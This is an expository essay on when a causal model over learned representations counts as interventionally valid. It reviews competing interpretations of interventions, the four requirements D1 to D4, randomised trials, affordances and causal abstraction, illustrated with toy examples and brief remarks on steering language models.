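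- An action is something that people can do in the world, including leaving everything alone. Each action $a$ leads to some distribution of the raw data $X^*$, such as the pixels of a picture.
- A representation is a function of the raw data, $Z^* = h(X^*)$.
- A causal model $M$ over the representation has a conditional distribution for each variable given its direct causes, and each intervention $d$ replaces one or more of them.
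- An interpretation, $\text{Int}$, specifies which of the model's interventions each action implements. An action may implement none.

They call a model "compatible" if it matches the data when nobody acts. A compatible model is interventionally valid if, for every action $a$ and every intervention $d$ that the model covers,

$$d \in \text{Int}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; P^a(Z^*) = P_M^{\,d}(Z).$$

In words, whenever an action counts as an intervention, the action's actual result has to match the model's prediction for that intervention.

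Validity is stronger than what Jørgensen and colleagues call emulation, which requires only that each action's result match *some* intervention in the model. Emulation is almost always possible. If the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, we can split any joint distribution into one factor per variable and describe any change as an intervention that replaces all the factors. For example, Omar's first result matches an intervention on both variables in Sofia's model, and a different intervention on both variables in her rival's model.

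Sofia interprets actions by the mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts if it gives the chosen variables the intended conditional distributions, leaves the other conditional distributions unchanged, and creates no dependence that the graph rules out. Together, these three conditions determine the whole joint distribution, which is exactly the model's prediction, so an action counts as an intervention if and only if the prediction comes true. Under this circular interpretation, every compatible model is valid, including those with arrows pointing the wrong way.

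### Four reasonable requirements

We might hope to find a better interpretation by writing down what a good one should do. Jørgensen and colleagues propose these requirements:

- D1: If the result of an action equals the model's prediction for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- D2: An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
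- D3: Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- D4: An action that creates dependences the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

At least for actions that change the distribution of the representation, only the circular interpretation meets all four conditions, even though each condition seems reasonable on its own.

To prove this, suppose that an interpretation meets the requirements and counts an action $a$ as the intervention $d$. By D4, the result of $a$ fits the graph, so some intervention $b$, perhaps on all the variables at once, reproduces it exactly. If we add $b$ to the interventions that the model covers, $a$ counts as $b$ by D1 and still counts as $d$ by D3. By D2, the model must then make the same prediction for $b$ and $d$. The prediction for $b$ is correct, so the prediction for $d$ is also correct,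 and $a$ could not have refuted the model.

In Sofia's model, Omar's second attempt matches the intervention that sets $A$ to 1 and $B$ to 5, so by D1 it counts as that intervention. It can't also count as setting only $B$ to 5, because the model predicts a different result for that. The attempt therefore doesn't test her prediction about $B$.

### Giving up one of the requirements

We have to drop something to make a model testable, and Jørgensen and colleagues describe one interpretation that drops D1. It counts only "perfect" interventions, which make a variable independent of its direct causes. Each of the other variables must still depend on its direct causes or, if it has none, keep its usual distribution.

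Under another interpretation, which drops D2, an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable's conditional distribution to the intended one, whatever else it changes. One action can then count as several interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues call this the single-node interpretation, because a model passes if every available action behaves like an intervention on a single variable.

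Both interpretations keep D4. Applying them to Omar's three attempts, and assuming that the models cover all the interventions in question, gives these results:

| Attempt | $A$ causes $B$, perfect | $A$ causes $B$, single-node | $B$ causes $A$, perfect | $B$ causes $A$, single-node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

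The first attempt counts as giving $A$ an average of 2, so Sofia's model predicts that $B$ will also average 2, but $B$ averages 0. Only the third attempt distinguishes the two models, and only under the single-node interpretation. Under the perfect interpretation, the rival model passes because $A$ is independent of $B$ when $B$ is constant at 5, so the action counts as an intervention on both variables.

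Under the single-node interpretation, Sofia's model is the better one if the third attempt is the only available action. If the other two attempts are also available, both models are rejected. The interpretation's main weakness is that one clumsy action can refute a model that makes correct predictions about careful ones.

Dropping only D4 would not help Omar, because it lets us reject only graphs in which some pair of variables has no arrow between them. Jørgensen and colleagues give an artificial example of dropping only D3, but they don't recommend doing so.

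Another proposed interpretation drops both D1 and D2. Suppose someone wants to know how smoking one pack of cigarettes in a week would affect their heart. Researchers pay volunteers to smoke a pack, but the volunteers also start exercising to make up for it. The result doesn't answer the question, and one explanation is that smoking while exercising is not the simplest way to smoke a pack. The proposal is therefore to keep only the least complex of the actions that count as an intervention under the single-node interpretation.

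This excludes many clumsy actions, but it requires a measure of complexity that comes from outside the model. If we called an action complex because it changes many of the model's conditional distributions, we would again be using the model to decide which experiments can test it.

### One model and six positions

Jørgensen and colleagues use a simple game to show that the choice of complexity measure can determine whether a model is valid. A player moves to one of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even positions give −1. Players normally choose all six equally often, so they get +1 two-thirds of the time on the left and one-third of the time on the right.

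Someone records only the side and the reward, and proposes the model "side causes reward". It predicts that sending a player left gives a two-thirds chance of +1. Whether this is correct depends on which actions count as sending a player left:

| Interpretation | Actions that count as "go left" | Chance of +1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Going left in any way that wins two-thirds of the time | 2/3 | Passes |
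| Perfect | None | – | Passes without a test |
| Single-node | Going left in any way at all | From 0 to 1 | Fails |
| Simplest, meaning least specific | Choosing among 1, 2 and 3 at random | 2/3 | Passes |
| Simplest, meaning fewest steps | Always going to 2, the nearest position | 0 | Fails |

In the fourth row, an action is simpler the more evenly it spreads players over the positions, and Jørgensen and colleagues measure that evenness by entropy. This gives the same answer as choosing randomly among detailed interventions, as Xia and Bareinboim do. In the last row, positions 2 and 5 are two steps from the start and the others are three, so the simplest way to go left always loses.

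Both measures are valid. An organiser who tells players to go left and lets them pick a spot needs the first measure, and one who knows they will take the shortest route needs the second. The positions, rewards and model are the same in every row, so we can't answer "Does side cause reward?" until we specify which of these actions we mean.

The second row shows a separate problem. Under the perfect interpretation, no action counts as one of the interventions covered, so no action tests the model. A useful claim of validity should therefore also state which actions test the model.

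### A definition of causal representation

Most theorems about recovering causal variables assume that the world contains a true set of them. Jørgensen and colleagues instead define a causal representation by what it lets us predict. Given an interpretation and a set of interventions, a representation is causal if some causal model over it covers those interventions and is interventionally valid. They believe this is the first definition based on a representation's properties rather than on a stipulated ground truth.

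Any representation with a compatible model qualifies under the circular interpretation, but some, such as the pair of total cholesterol and risk score, don't qualify under the others. With the earlier numbers, and with LDL and HDL varying independently and equally, a model in which the total causes the score predicts that adding 1 to the average total adds 0.5 to the average score. But adding 1 unit of LDL raises the score by 2. Under both the perfect and the single-node interpretations, this is an intervention on the total, so the model fails. Under the single-node interpretation, a model in which the score causes the total also fails. No causal model of the two is valid if it has to cover interventions on both the total and the score.

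Merging variables can also produce a valid model. Suppose two tributaries contribute equally to a river's level, and engineers can set the flow of either or both. A model with a separate variable for each tributary is invalid under the single-node interpretation, because setting both flows also counts as setting only one. If we replace the two flows with their sum, every action becomes an intervention on that sum, and the model is valid.

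No causal representation is unique. If every available action behaves like an intervention on one variable, we can replace each variable with an invertible function of itself, and the new representation is just as valid under the single-node interpretation. For example, a forecast of a river's level is as testable in feet as in metres. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that calling one of these equivalent representations the ground truth is arbitrary.

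The alternatives can even disagree about the direction of causation. Suppose that lamp 1 is on half the time and influences lamp 2, which matches it 60% of the time. Whenever people force lamp 2 on or off, they also reset lamp 1 at random so that it matches lamp 2 in 60% of cases. Whenever they force lamp 1 on or off, they also set lamp 2 by tossing a fair coin. The results are the same as if lamp 2 influenced lamp 1, and each action looks like an intervention on a single lamp. The single-node interpretation therefore accepts the reversed model and rejects the one we started with. The reversal requires a suspicious coincidence between what people do to the two lamps. Jørgensen and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that the absence of such fine-tuning may be fundamental to causal models, but their definition allows it.

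A representation that outputs 0 for every picture is causal by this definition. An intervention on it would have to change that output, which no action does, so no action counts as an intervention and the model makes no errors. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this and list further properties we may want, such as that people can carry out the interventions, that each variable has its own intervention, or that the representation discards little information. They don't say which to require, and describe the choice as a neglected question.

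### Why identifying the variables is not enough

An identifiability theorem can hold, with all its assumptions satisfied, while the model it recovers fails under a new action. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an example with two variables whose correlation is 0.5, the same as between the river level and the hours of bridge closure. In terms of the town, and in standard units, the example has three actions:

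| Action | Average river level | Average closure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Engineers raise the river | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The council sets closures at random | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A dam release raises the river and washes debris against the bridge | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a learner has pictures from only the first three rows, and the pictures are a linear mixture of the two variables. Each action in those rows is a perfect intervention on one variable, so by an existing theorem the learner can recover both variables up to order and scale. It can also recover the graph, in which the river causes closures.

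Then someone releases the water. The river level has the same distribution as when the engineers raised it, and closures still depend on that level, so the release counts as an intervention on the river level under both the perfect and the single-node interpretations. The model predicts an average closure of 0.5, but the actual average is 1.

We would probably say that the release was not a clean intervention on the river, and here we could cite the debris as evidence. But the theorem doesn't justify that judgment, because its assumptions concern the data the learner received, not every action someone might take later. To infer validity from identifiability, we also need assumptions about those actions.

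### Can randomised studies settle the matter?

Yao and colleagues, who developed T-MEX, count a causal model of the underlying variables as true if it agrees with the results of randomised studies.

This removes the circularity as Sofia introduced it. Researchers normally decide how to carry out a trial before they see its results, so they can't discard a trial merely because the outcome is inconvenient. Of the four requirements, they give up D1, because an action that happens to produce the predicted result doesn't count unless it followed the protocol. Random assignment also rules out common causes of the assignment and the outcome.

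Randomizing an assignment doesn't determine what the assignment changes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each player in the six-position game goes left or right. In one trial, the players choose their own spot on that side, and each spot is chosen equally often. In another, a steward leads them to the nearest spot on that side.

| Trial | Left players who win +1 | Right players who win +1 |
|---|---|---|
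| Players choose a spot | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Steward leads them to the nearest spot | 0 | 1 |

Both trials randomise the side perfectly, and neither changes the reward at any position. The model's predictions match the results of the first trial but not the second. The smoking example would have the same problem if a coin toss decided which volunteers smoke, because the smokers would still be the ones exercising.

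Relying on agreement with randomised studies therefore replaces the question of which actions are interventions with the question of which trials test the right variable. For many purposes this is good enough. In the ant experiment that Yao and colleagues analysed, biologists physically treated the ants, and other biologists could repeat the treatment. Jørgensen and colleagues also think scientists usually rely on protocols and background knowledge to restrict what counts as an intervention, often without spelling this out. They doubt that there is a consensus on what counts for variables that an encoder finds in pixels. They see even less reason to expect one when a language model proposes the experiments, a human carries them out, and the language model evaluates the result.

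### What the available interactions can reveal

Joshi and colleagues instead start from what an investigator can do. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for the interactions that a system makes possible. For a language model, these include changing the prompt, overwriting activations and editing weights. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and we can't tell them apart until we have a magnet.

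What we can identify therefore depends on the interactions available to us. If the sentiment and the topic of a text always change together in the available data, no method can show which part of a representation stands for sentiment and which for topic. If two representations behave identically under every available interaction, we can treat them as equivalent and don't need to ask which is the ground truth. Joshi and colleagues agree with Jørgensen and colleagues on this point. This view also explains the failure after the dam release, an interaction that the learner's data didn't include.

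Part of this account avoids the circularity, because we can tell two things apart by doing the same thing to both and comparing the results. The two filings behave differently when we bring the magnet close, whatever we call that action.

It is harder to say which variable an action changes. Suppose that adding a certain vector to a language model's activations makes its reviews more cheerful and also shifts their topic from plumbing to holidays. Two researchers could agree about every output, yet one might call this a clumsy intervention on sentiment and the other a clean intervention on a variable that combines sentiment and topic. Texts that differ in sentiment but not in topic would show that the two can vary separately, but not whether adding this vector counts as an intervention on sentiment. If both researchers may use the circular interpretation, further interactions can't refute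 either of them.

Joshi and colleagues argue that unsupervised methods still rely on supervision, which enters through the choice of interactions and again when people interpret the results. Their account makes the choice of interactions explicit. Jørgensen and colleagues call the second choice an interpretation.

### Where the ambiguity stops in a neural network

Work on causal abstraction, such as that of Geiger and colleagues on interchange interventions, links each intervention on a high-level variable to interventions on a more detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues object that we then need to know which actions implement the detailed interventions, and that finding out may require a still more detailed model, and so on without end.

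They make an exception for artificial neural networks. A program computes each activation from earlier ones, so the graph is known, and overwriting an activation is an operation in that program. Even the circular interpretation causes no problem at this level, because although other graphs would also satisfy it, we have independent reasons to prefer the one the program implements.

The exception covers activations, not the concepts researchers associate with them. Joshi and colleagues warn that patching or steering may also change how the rest of the network processes a variable. The measured effect can then depend on the patch's source or strength as well as the variable.

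Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers could train it on human ratings of its answers or use constitutional AI, in which a model rates answers against written principles. Either method might increase honesty while also changing the model's tone or how often it refuses requests. Researchers have no shared convention for deciding whether the two methods count as the same intervention. If a causal theory of honesty correctly predicts the effects of one method but not the other, its supporters can blame the training method instead of the theory, unless they said in advance which methods count.
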